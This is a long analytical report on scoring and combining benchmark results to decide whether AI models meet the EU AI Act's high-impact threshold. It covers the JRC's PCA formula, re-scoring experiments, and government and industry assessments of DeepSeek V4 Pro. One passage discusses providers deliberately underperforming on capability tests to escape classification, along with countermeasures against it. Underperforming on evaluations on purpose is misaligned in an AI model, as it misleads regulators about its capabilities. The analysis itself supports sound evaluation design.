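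On the trial data, a plain average of the four scores passes the same nine models. But being able to choose the weights gives the authority a lot of power over close cases. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, averages 63.5% and GPT-4o averages 63.8%. Mistral Large is ahead only in mathematics. It would pass if the authority raised the weight of MATH-level-5 from 25% to 30% and divided the rest equally, and either weighting would be easy to defend.

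This seems to weaken the case for PCA. If its weights are nearly equal, equal weights would give much the same ranking and would not change whenever a new model joined the table. The advantage of PCA is that a regulator can say it did not pick the weights with a particular company in mind, but a regulator that committed to equal weights in advance could say the same.

### The tiered version

Running all six benchmarks would be a waste for models that are clearly weak, so the study also proposes testing in steps:

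1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is not considered to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the combined score.

Hobbhahn and colleagues say these percentages are only illustrative. The second step is also ambiguous. It could remove models that miss either minimum, or only models that miss both. The study's summary mentions poor performance on "individual benchmarks", which suggests that missing one minimum is enough.

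The steps save a lot of testing. In the trial, MMLU-Pro would eliminate 19 of the 33 models. The second step would eliminate three more if missing one minimum is enough, but only one more if a model has to miss both. None of these models would have passed the full formula, so in this sample the steps save money without changing any verdict.

Testing in steps could change the outcome for a more specialised model. The full formula lets high scores on some tests make up for low scores on others, but a model that misses the first minimum score is eliminated however well it would do on the rest. Suppose a model scores 60% on MMLU-Pro, 70% on GPQA-diamond and 95% on the other two tests. Its combined score would be 2.67, well above GPT-4o's and third in the trial, yet it would be eliminated at the first step. That may be acceptable under a definition that stresses generality, but the study presents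 the steps only as a way to save money and doesn't discuss whether such a model should escape the heavier duties.

### How robust the ranking is

The researchers made three kinds of changes to the data and compared the new rankings with the original one. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
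|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.966 |
| Noise of 5 points | 0.913 |
| Noise of 10 points | 0.818 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| 1 model removed (average of 100 random draws) | 0.999 |
| 2 models removed | 0.998 |
| 5 models removed | 0.997 |
| 10 models removed | 0.993 |
| 20 models removed | 0.978 |
| 30 models removed | 0.813 |

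For noise of 10 points, the study gives two values of tau side by side, 0.7208 and 0.8182. The 33 models form 528 pairs, and each pair that changes order lowers tau by 1/264. Changing 48 pairs gives 0.8182, but no whole number of changed pairs gives 0.7208, so 0.8182 must be the correct value.

Removing one benchmark changes the order of 18 to 23 pairs out of 528, and removing two changes 31 to 53. The lowest value, 0.799, comes from dropping MMLU-Pro and HumanEval together. The main text of the study concludes from these results that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, but the annex describes the tests as preliminary and says a more rigorous analysis is needed.

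The caution is justified because, as with composite indices, a verdict can change while the overall ranking barely moves. A tau of 0.966 therefore does not rule out a highly uncertain verdict. Mistral Large is only 0.05 below GPT-4o, a gap equivalent to about three questions on GPQA-diamond. If each score of both models gets random noise of 2.5 points and the coefficients stay fixed, Mistral Large overtakes GPT-4o about 39% of the time.

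Hobbhahn and colleagues consider even the smallest noise large, and probably larger than the effect of showing a model a few worked examples before the test. But GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 44% has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. Noise of 2.5 points is therefore a realistic level of uncertainty for a single test.

The tests that remove models have a different weakness, which is that they choose the models at random. A real pool changes systematically, for example when a developer withholds its results or the regulator drops an older generation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which applied PCA to benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave, found that leaving out Meta's models changed the result. In the JRC trial, removing the four models with weak HumanEval results also changes a verdict, although the effect of removing a few models almost disappears when averaged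 over 100 random draws.

The tests also do not show that the method would work equally well with a different set of benchmarks. The researchers argue that rankings of models tend to carry over from one benchmark to another, but the work they cite for this compared two collections of images. They acknowledge that the pool of models and benchmarks is volatile, and that they have not fully shown how to interpret the combined score.

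### Updates and deliberate underperformance

The study recommends a review every six months in which the regulator would replace saturated benchmarks, move the line and revise the instructions for running the tests. The new line would fall between the weakest model in the most advanced group and the strongest model outside it. As the line rises, some models would lose their status. The researchers think lowering it would make little sense while capabilities keep improving.

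This procedure has to start from a list of the most advanced models, which is also what the formula is meant to produce. The regulator can then use the formula to apply its judgement consistently to new models, but the formula can't replace that judgement. Changing the set of benchmarks also changes the coefficients and the zero point, so a score of 1.2 from one half-year would mean something different in the next.

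A provider contesting its classification benefits from a low score, so the study includes measures against deliberate underperformance. It would bar providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores. Statistical checks and whistleblower reports would help catch violations, and the regulator could keep some questions hidden. If the regulator used the provider's stated method and got a substantially better result, the regulator's result would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect concern for reputation to deter providers from underperforming, since customers look at the same benchmarks.

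For the four question-based tests, the instructions are precise and leave little discretion. Models reason step by step without worked examples, and on every test except MMLU-Pro the score is the average of three runs. For agents, the study specifies only a few basic tools, and it acknowledges that weak results are easier to produce in agent tests. The case for a fixed procedure has since become stronger. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) noted that published results from one week in September made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look better at agentic coding than OpenAI's GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. He thought the reality was more complicated, because developers had published too little about how they ran the tests.

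### Which of the six tests still separate the leaders

Models were already scoring close to the maximum on some of the suggested benchmarks when the study appeared. In the trial, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval. The researchers thought it plausible that HumanEval no longer distinguished between frontier models by May 2025, and that MMLU-Pro was almost saturated. They were more confident about GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, but that assessment dates from February 2025.

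There appear to be no public results for the leading models of late 2026 on all six tests, run in the same way. Given how much models have improved since the trial, HumanEval and MATH-level-5 almost certainly no longer separate the leaders, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond probably do so only weakly. A GPQA-diamond score of 90% has a sampling error of about two points, which could easily exceed the gap between two leading models. The agent tests are the most likely to remain useful, though a version with only 50 tasks could miss small differences.

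The leaders still differ on other tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports separate versions of Epoch AI's index for the two fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. On the general index, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. When two models are this close, the share of software tests in the set could determine which ranks first. Half the tests in the JRC study's set are software tests.

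### Responses and official use

The study attracted little public attention. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) summarised the whole collection, but there appears to be no published reply to the formula itself. The *ADELE technical blog*, about a project that rates AI systems on predefined abilities, criticises factor analysis and PCA in ways that also apply to the formula. It calls for better alternatives, arguing that these methods explain and predict little, and that a theory with only one to three underlying abilities is inconsistent with the uneven abilities of real models.

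The charge of inconsistency is overstated, because a strong general ability combined with smaller strengths on particular benchmarks would produce both a large first principal component (PC1) and uneven profiles. The complaint about prediction is also hard to reconcile with Zhu's finding that a simple average explained 77% of the variation in scores on held-out benchmarks. But the critics are right that a single score hides the unevenness, which matters most in a close case.

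Other researchers have raised broader concerns. Kearns observes that the AI Act in effect leaves technical experts to decide what "high-impact capabilities" covers, and wants them to use measurement methods from the social sciences. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks. All three editors of the JRC study co-wrote it, so the JRC knew of the objections when it published the proposal.

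There is no sign that the European Commission has used the formula. In its answers to common questions about the Act, it still bases classification on the computation threshold. According to LexisNexis, the work it had de-prioritised for 2026 included systemic-risk criteria.

Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted a multi-disciplinary group of experts to oversee the choice of benchmarks, a role the scientific panel could take on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and had recently held its first meeting. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose work will include testing and evaluating models. The announcement does not mention a set of benchmarks or a rule for combining them.

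## Re-scoring experiments: the same scores under different rules

A re-scoring experiment applies a different rule, different weights or a different set of tasks to a finished table of benchmark scores. The models and their answers stay the same, so any change in the ranking comes from the scoring. Most published experiments measure how much the ranking changes. The AI Act's test is narrower, because it depends on whether one model still reaches a fixed threshold. The scores in the JRC study are detailed enough to check this directly.

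### Experiments from 2021 to 2024

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-scored more than 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, by averaging each model's scores over different combinations of tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models ranked first, and nearly 60 of the 70 rankings differed from one another in their top three. Many of the models were variants of the transformer architecture, so their scores were probably close together, as the scores of frontier models are.

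They found similar effects outside language. When they tested 32 image models on three groups of tasks, 19 in total, a different model came first in each group. For eleven models designed to handle long inputs, they list four task sets, each leaving out one of five tasks, and three different models come first across the four sets. Seven game-playing agents also ranked differently by mean score than by median score across 46 Atari games, because agents score orders of magnitude higher than people on a few games, and those games dominate the mean.

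*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) re-ranked the systems on the public leaderboards of SuperGLUE (22 systems) and its predecessor GLUE (30 systems), keeping all the tasks but replacing the arithmetic mean with seven alternatives. These included the geometric mean, the Borda count, plurality (which counts only first places) and the Dowdall rule (which gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on). On GLUE, all seven alternatives kept the same system in first place, and each kept at least six of the mean's top seven. On SuperGLUE, three of the seven put a different system first.

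That winner was the human baseline, the score people achieved on the same tasks, which both leaderboards list among the systems. On GLUE, people came 15th by the arithmetic mean but second under the Dowdall rule, because they had the best score on several tasks. Whether a system has overtaken people is close to the question in the AI Act, with people as the reference model, and the answer depended almost entirely on the rule.

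Rofin and colleagues also report very low values of Kendall's tau between the mean and the other rules, but at least one of these values cannot be right. On SuperGLUE, the Borda count and the mean put the same systems in the top one, top three and top five, and in the bottom five and bottom seven. The two rules could therefore order at most 58 of the 231 pairs of systems differently, so tau must be about 0.5 or higher, but the paper gives 0.24. The lists of leading systems are therefore better evidence than the correlations.

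The results also depended on how the tasks were weighted. Rofin and colleagues looked for task weights that would let a given system beat or tie every other system head-to-head, and found them for 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE. One of these, Google's T5, beats or ties every other system if two of the tasks get half the weight each and the rest get none.

### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, looked for a general pattern behind such results. They studied seven suites that average scores and eleven that use win rates. For each suite they measured diversity, meaning how much the ranking of models differs between tasks, on a scale from 0 (the rankings are identical) to 1 (the rankings look random). They then measured how much a change that should be irrelevant could alter the overall ranking.

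For the suites that average scores, the irrelevant change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact, a model's expected score becomes

α × (original score) + (1 − α) × (score against random answers)

The second term is the same for every model, so the task still ranks the models in the same order, but every gap between them shrinks to α times its size. In an average, this has the same effect as multiplying the task's weight by α. Zhang and Hardt's experiment is therefore also a search for the weights that change the ranking most.

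They report the share of pairs that change order, which converts to Kendall's tau as 1 − 2 × share. On an early version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models, the worst weights they found reversed 54% of pairs among the top 100 models. That is a tau of −0.08, so the new ranking had almost no correlation with the old one. The leaderboard's benchmarks had a diversity of 0.82. GLUE had a diversity of only 0.16, and the worst weights reversed 11% of pairs, for a tau of 0.78. Across the suites, diversity and sensitivity correlated at 0.96.

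These are worst cases, found by a search that could shrink a task's weight to a hundredth of its original size or less. No regulator would choose such weights. But even when every task had to keep at least half its weight, the search reversed the order of 13% of pairs and moved one model by about 45 places out of 100.

For the suites that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models and then added weaker ones to the pool. In more than half of the eleven suites, adding a well-chosen set of weaker models could move one of the leaders by at least half the length of the ranking. The correlation with diversity was weaker here, at 0.61, and they suspect missing scores are part of the reason.

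This trade-off is awkward for the AI Act because the word "generality" in Recital 111 suggests a broad set of tests. Tests in a broader set are more likely to rank models differently, which makes the result depend more on how the regulator combines them. A narrow set of similar tests would give stable results, but only about a narrower ability.

### Leaderboards from 2025 and 2026

A later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard averaged six benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) re-scored its 4,576 models under random weights, and the leader changed 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. Two of the six benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks), correlated at 0.96, so equal weights counted nearly the same measurement twice.

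Sha and Zhao also show that a composite can summarise its parts poorly. In a selected group of 188 models, scores in mathematics and in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, correlated at −0.64. If two standardised scores correlate at r, their equally weighted sum correlates with each of them at √((1 + r) ÷ 2), which is 0.42 here. Sha and Zhao prove that no other positive weights would raise both correlations. Across all 4,576 models, the same two tests correlated at about +0.5, and Sha and Zhao attribute the difference to model size. The negative correlation is specific to the selected group, but it fits the pattern described in the section on latent-ability models, where correlations weaken or reverse among similar models.

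Experiments on newer models have found smaller effects, mostly below first place. *LivingArena* (2026) scores models both for answering questions and for writing questions that other models get wrong. GPT-5.5 came first at every weighting tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview fell from second when only answers counted to fifth once question writing received a quarter of the weight, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from fifth to third. If Gemini 3.5 Flash were the reference model, this change in weighting would change whether the DeepSeek model was found to match the frontier.

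*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how models adapt their style to a prompt, found the same top four models under every composite rule it tried. The order of the top three depended on the weights, and the paper calls that order an artefact. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) instead changed the mix of subjects in its test sets. In both English and Korean, just over half of its comparisons showed a significant shift in a model's ranks, although the overall structure of the leaderboard could remain intact.

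Other experiments found almost no effect. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well 26 models handle long texts, combines three scores with a harmonic mean. Switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places. *FinTrace* (2026) tests how well 13 models use financial tools. Its top three stayed the same whichever metric the researchers dropped and however they combined the rest. Some of the alternative schemes swapped only the models in eighth and ninth place, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

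These results are compatible with the less stable ones. *ATLAS* and *FinTrace* each combine several measures of one kind of work, and those measures probably agree with each other more than tests of mathematics and programming do. *ATLAS* also changed only the type of mean, which usually matters less than changing the weights or the tasks.

The rule can also change how easy a result is to manipulate, even when the ranking looks stable. Gordienko and colleagues studied rigging using the scores of 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. A typical model would have to train on the test questions of 16 subjects to reach first place under the arithmetic mean, and about 44 subjects under mean win rate.

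### Thirty-two models against GPT-4o

None of these experiments counts verdicts against a fixed reference model, except where the human baseline happens to serve as one. Hobbhahn and colleagues published a table of four scores for each of 33 models, which makes such a count possible. The counts below are a new calculation from those scores. GPT-4o is the reference model, as in the study's own trial, which leaves 32 models to compare with it. A score equal to GPT-4o's counts as a match.

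| Rule | Models that pass, out of 32 | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Match GPT-4o on all four benchmarks | 4 | o3-mini, o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Match on at least three | 6 | The four above, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 8 | The six above, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-72B |
| The study's PC1 formula | 8 | The same eight |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 9 | The same eight, Mistral Large |
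| Match on at least two | 10 | The same eight, GPT-4o mini, Amazon's Nova Pro |
| Match on at least one | 15 | The ten above, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B |

Between 4 and 15 models pass, depending on the rule. Four models pass under every rule, 17 fail under every rule, and the other 11 pass under some rules and fail under others.

The strictest and the most lenient rule account for much of that range, and few people would defend either as a reading of "match or exceed". Under the remaining rules, six models always pass, 21 always fail, and five pass under some rules and fail under others. The choice among these rules therefore makes no difference for most models, but it decides the outcome for five of the 11 that pass under at least one.

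The rules differ in which models they admit as well as in how strict they are. The two-of-four rule admits GPT-4o mini and Nova Pro and rejects Mistral Large, while the geometric mean admits Mistral Large and rejects the other two. Nova Pro's second match is an exact tie with GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond, at 43.9%, so it would have failed the two-of-four rule with one more wrong answer there.

Changing the set of benchmarks has an effect of similar size. With the arithmetic mean and equal weights, 8 models pass on all four benchmarks. The number changes when one benchmark is missing:

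- without MMLU-Pro, 10 pass
- without GPQA-diamond, 9 pass
- without MATH-level-5, 6 pass
- without HumanEval, 9 pass

Mathematics matters most because GPT-4o is comparatively weak at it. Gemini 1.5 Flash beats GPT-4o by 13.8 points on MATH-level-5, and Qwen2.5-72B beats it by 12.7. Without those leads, both models fall below the threshold.

### How many weightings each model survives

The section on averages and composite indices showed that weights can decide the verdict whenever a candidate leads the reference model on one benchmark and trails on another. Eleven of the 32 models have this mixed profile or come close (Nova Pro has one lead, one tie and two deficits). The next table lists the seven that match GPT-4o on two or three benchmarks, or come near it on average. The first four columns show the model's lead over GPT-4o on each benchmark, in percentage points. The fifth shows how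 often the model passes under the weighted arithmetic mean, with all possible sets of weights equally likely. The last shows how often it passes when each weight must lie between 15% and 35%.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Passes under | Weights of 15–35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.8 | +11.2 | +18.6 | −1.8 | over 99% | Always passes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +2.8 | +17.2 | +23.9 | −4.2 | 98% | Always passes |
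| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −5.1 | +9.6 | +13.8 | −7.9 | 71% | Depends |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.1 | +1.0 | +12.7 | −7.9 | 57% | Depends |
| Mistral Large | −3.8 | −2.0 | +8.0 | −3.6 | 37% | Depends |
| GPT-4o mini | −10.3 | +0.5 | +4.5 | −2.4 | 22% | Always fails |
| Nova Pro | −4.7 | 0 | +1.6 | −8.5 | 4% | Always fails |

Limiting the weights removes most of the cases where a model's result depends on the weights chosen. With every weight between 15% and 35%, six of the 32 models always pass, 23 always fail, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large can still go either way. A regulator could treat these three as close cases that need other evidence.

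GPT-4o ranked ninth by the study's formula, among many models with similar scores. Fewer verdicts depend on the rule when the reference model is o1-preview, one of the two strongest models in the table. No other model matches o1-preview on three of the four benchmarks. Under the two means, the PC1 formula and the two-of-four rule, only o3-mini passes. o1-preview leads o3-mini by 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro and 5.5 on GPQA-diamond but trails it on the other two benchmarks, so neither model is ahead on all four.

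### Errors in the table

Under the most lenient rule, a single faulty score can also be enough for a model to pass. Llama 2 7B passes only because of its implausible 73.3% on MATH-level-5. Llama 3 8B passes on the same test by a tenth of a point, with 47.7%, although the much larger Llama 3 70B scored 25.5%. Gemini 1.0 Pro's 50.0% on GPQA-diamond, six points above GPT-4o, also looks too high for a model that scored 46.7% on MMLU-Pro. So three of the five models that this rule adds may pass because of a faulty score.

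Averaging reduces the effect of such errors. Llama 2 7B's mean over the four benchmarks is 34.0%, far below GPT-4o's 63.8%, so its mathematics score would not change the verdict under either mean. The rule that requires a match on all four benchmarks has the opposite weakness, because one wrongly low score is enough to fail a model. No rule can correct for a test run that went wrong, as DeepSeek-R1's did, and that model fails under all seven rules.

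Hobbhahn and colleagues meant the table only as a mock example, and its newest models date from January 2025. It also lacks agent tests, which would probably widen the disagreement between benchmarks. The counts therefore can't establish which models match the frontier in late 2026. They illustrate how verdicts change with the rule when the scores are like those a regulator might receive, including the occasional bad one.

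### Mistral Large under eleven scorings

Mistral Large (November 2024) is the closest case in the table. It trails GPT-4o by 3.8, 2.0 and 3.6 points on three benchmarks, a total of 9.4, and leads by 8.0 in mathematics. The next table shows how it fares under eleven ways of scoring the same results.

| Scoring | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63.45 | 63.80 | Fails |
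| PC1 formula | 0.942 | 0.993 | Fails |
| Mean of ratios to GPT-4o | 1.008 | 1 | Passes |
| Geometric mean | 61.2 | 61.0 | Passes |
| Harmonic mean | 59.0 | 58.4 | Passes |
| Lowest single score | 41.9 | 43.9 | Fails |
| Benchmarks matched | 1 of 4 | – | Passes only if one is enough |
| Mean without MMLU-Pro | 61.4 | 60.6 | Passes |
| Mean without GPQA-diamond | 70.6 | 70.4 | Passes |
| Mean without MATH-level-5 | 66.1 | 69.2 | Fails |
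| Mean without HumanEval | 55.7 | 55.0 | Passes |

Mistral Large qualifies under the geometric mean but not under the arithmetic mean, even though the geometric mean has a reputation for being stricter with uneven models. This happens because the geometric mean depends on the ratios between scores. Mistral Large's 55.6% in mathematics is 16.8% higher than GPT-4o's 47.6%, while its deficits on the other three tests are between 4% and 5.2%. Multiplying the four ratios gives 1.015, just above 1. GPT-4o, the reference model, has the more uneven profile, with a very high score in programming and low ones in science and mathematics, so the geometric mean penalises it more than the candidate.

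Under the strictest power mean, which counts only a model's lowest score, Mistral Large fails because its weakest result, on GPQA-diamond, is two points below GPT-4o's. As the means go from most forgiving to strictest, the model therefore fails, then passes, then fails again.

The verdict is just as sensitive to weights. Let w be the weight of MATH-level-5, with the other three benchmarks sharing the rest equally. Mistral Large passes when

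8.0 × w ≥ 9.4 × (1 − w) ÷ 3

which is true once w is just over 28.1%, so the 30% considered in the previous section is more than it needs. The model also passes when any one of the three tests on which it trails is missing, because each removal raises the weight of mathematics to a third.

A provider in Mistral's position could therefore contest its classification using an arithmetic mean, and the Commission could respond using a geometric mean, with both calculating correctly from the same scores. In a case this close, a better reading is that the tests don't distinguish the two models. Whether that counts as a "match" is a legal question, and the choice of average would decide it by accident.

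### Why a high Kendall's tau can hide changed verdicts

Leaderboard developers often defend their rule for combining scores by showing that other rules give a similar ranking, usually with a Kendall's tau above 0.9. Hobbhahn and colleagues use this argument to call their method robust. But tau gives every pair of models equal weight, while a verdict depends only on pairs that include the reference model.

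GPT-4o belongs to only 32 of the 528 pairs in their table, or 6%. In a field of m models, any one model belongs to 2 ÷ m of the pairs, which would be 0.04% for the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Nearly all of the statistic therefore measures whether the rule preserves the order of models other than the one being assessed.

Under the arithmetic mean, removing MATH-level-5 reverses 21 of the 528 pairs and creates one tie, which makes tau about 0.92. Nineteen of the reversals change no verdict. For example, Llama 3 8B drops below Claude 3 Sonnet, but both are far below the line. In the other two, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B fall behind GPT-4o. Together, these two reversals lower tau by less than 0.01, but they mean that two of the eight models that had passed now fail.

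Two hypothetical changes to the ranking show more clearly that a higher tau doesn't mean fewer changes in the legal verdicts. If GPT-4o fell from ninth place to last while the other 32 models kept their order, only 24 pairs would reverse and tau would be 0.91. Yet all 32 would now pass, so the legal test would no longer distinguish between them. If the ten weakest models instead reversed their order, 45 pairs would reverse and tau would fall to 0.83, but no verdict would change.

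Real reversals also happen mostly between models with close scores, since models that are far apart rarely change places. This matters because a model whose status is in dispute is usually close to the line. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured such reversals on five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, using open models from five families, such as Llama and Qwen. Some questions favour one family over another even when the models are equally able overall, which test designers call differential item functioning (DIF). They kept the half of each benchmark with the least DIF, preserved the balance of subjects and difficulty, and scored the models again. To avoid circularity, they chose the questions using models from one group of developers and re-scored models from another group.

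The new rankings agreed closely with the old ones, with taus between 0.90 and 0.95. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order. The highest share was on MMLU-Pro, where the old order of these close pairs predicted the new one barely better than chance.

Using fewer questions explains part of this. When Zheng and Yang drew random halves with the same balance of subjects and difficulty, 11% to 35% of the close pairs reversed. Choosing questions by DIF raised the share of reversals by a further 17 to 29 percentage points on four of the five benchmarks, but made no difference on the fifth, a commonsense test called WinoGrande. The result suggests that a lead of under one point on a single benchmark is weak evidence of which model is better, even before anyone combines that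 benchmark with others. It doesn't suggest that the benchmarks are biased towards one developer, because no family gained consistently.

Statistical tests on leaderboards support the same conclusion. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard is better than the model ranked next to it. For 391 of them, the difference was too small to support the claim statistically. In the JRC table, Mistral Large and GPT-4o are ranked next to each other, 0.35 points apart on the arithmetic mean.

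## Indices and government assessments in use, 2025 and 2026

Several organisations already publish one overall figure for each model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates how many months Chinese models trail the American frontier, while Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis maintain indices that cover most leading models. None of them applies the AI Act, but each has had to choose benchmarks, a common scale and a rule for combining the scores. In spring 2026 all three assessed the same model and reached different results.

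### CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. Its first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, covered 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best US model beat the best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on almost every benchmark, which is close to a finding of Pareto dominance. It gives no overall score.

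In April 2026, DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five domains and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The table compares V4 Pro with two American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
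| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience (expert-level science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
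| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All | CAISI's capability scale | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them for their results. It kept PortBench private and used non-public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. V4 Pro's cyber score is an estimate based on part of the test.

The scale comes from the one-parameter version of item response theory. Each additional 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

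CAISI gave the five domains equal weight, and within each domain it gave the benchmarks equal weight. These weights matter more than the statistical method might suggest. If x is a model's result on a task, w the task's weight, θ the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty, the best-fitting θ satisfies

sum of w × x = sum of w × σ(θ − δ)

The left side is the model's weighted score. The right side rises with θ and is the same function for every model that took those tasks, so a higher weighted score always means a higher θ. CAISI's scale therefore ranks models with complete results exactly as a weighted average would. The method changes the distances between models and handles missing results, but it does not determine the weights.

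With only the nine benchmarks in the table, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test would each have a weight of 20%, and each mathematics test less than 7%. The actual fit used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

### How a score gap becomes a gap in months

CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted a trend line to the scores of successive frontier models. A model's lag behind such a line is the time between the date the line reached the model's score and the model's release date.

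Epoch AI publishes enough data to work through an example. On its index, V4 Pro scores 149.2 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. The same data give four different lags:

| Method | V4 Pro's lag |
|---|---|
| Gap to GPT-5.5 (9.4 points), divided by 14 points a year | 8.1 months |
| Time since a model first reached V4 Pro's score (GPT-5) | 8.5 months |
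| Time since the trend line reached V4 Pro's score | 9.2 months |
| Gap to GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader at the time (12.5 points), divided by 14 points a year | 10.7 months |

V4 Pro's score has a 90% interval of 147.5 to 151.2, which corresponds to a lag of 7.6 to 10.7 months on the trend line.

The lag depends on how fast the frontier moves as well as on the model. Before reasoning models, Epoch's frontier rose by 6 points a year, and at that rate a 9.4-point gap would be a lag of 19 months. A rule that let models trail by up to six months would allow a gap of 7 points at the current rate but only 3 at the old one.

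Epoch AI's average gaps are hard to convert between months and points. It reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose weights are public) have trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points. At the trend of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months. Epoch compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. These figures differ probably because the frontier moves in jumps, so the average gap in months need not equal the average gap in points divided by the trend.

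All these figures measure how long ago the frontier was at the model's level. *How far behind are open models?* separates this question from that of when open models will reach today's frontier. Only the first can be answered on the day a model is released.

### Two months or eight

According to CAISI, the results in DeepSeek's technical report made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. Artificial Analysis also rated it closer to the leaders than CAISI did.

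| Assessment | Where V4 Pro stood | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI summarises them | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis, version 4.0 | 2 points below GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | More than 2.6 months |
| CAISI | Level with GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Just below GPT-5 | 8 to 11 months |

MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a third-party copy of the Artificial Analysis ranking dated 7 June, listed V4 Pro at 51.5, GPT-5.3-Codex at 53.6 and GPT-5.5 at 60.2. On Epoch's index, V4 Pro is 7 points below GPT-5.3-Codex, a gap equal to about half a year of progress.

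The choice of benchmarks probably explains most of the difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's assessments. CAISI points to three tests that DeepSeek's report did not include: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking test. On those three, V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. On the other six tests in CAISI's table, V4 Pro is slightly ahead, 87.8% to 87.2%. The finding that V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 therefore depends on three of the nine tests.

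Epoch AI also placed V4 Pro near GPT-5, which makes it less certain that V4 Pro does well only on tests its developer could prepare for. However, some of Epoch's scores come from developers, and Epoch warns that open-weight models may be more heavily optimised for benchmarks, in which case its index would understate their lag.

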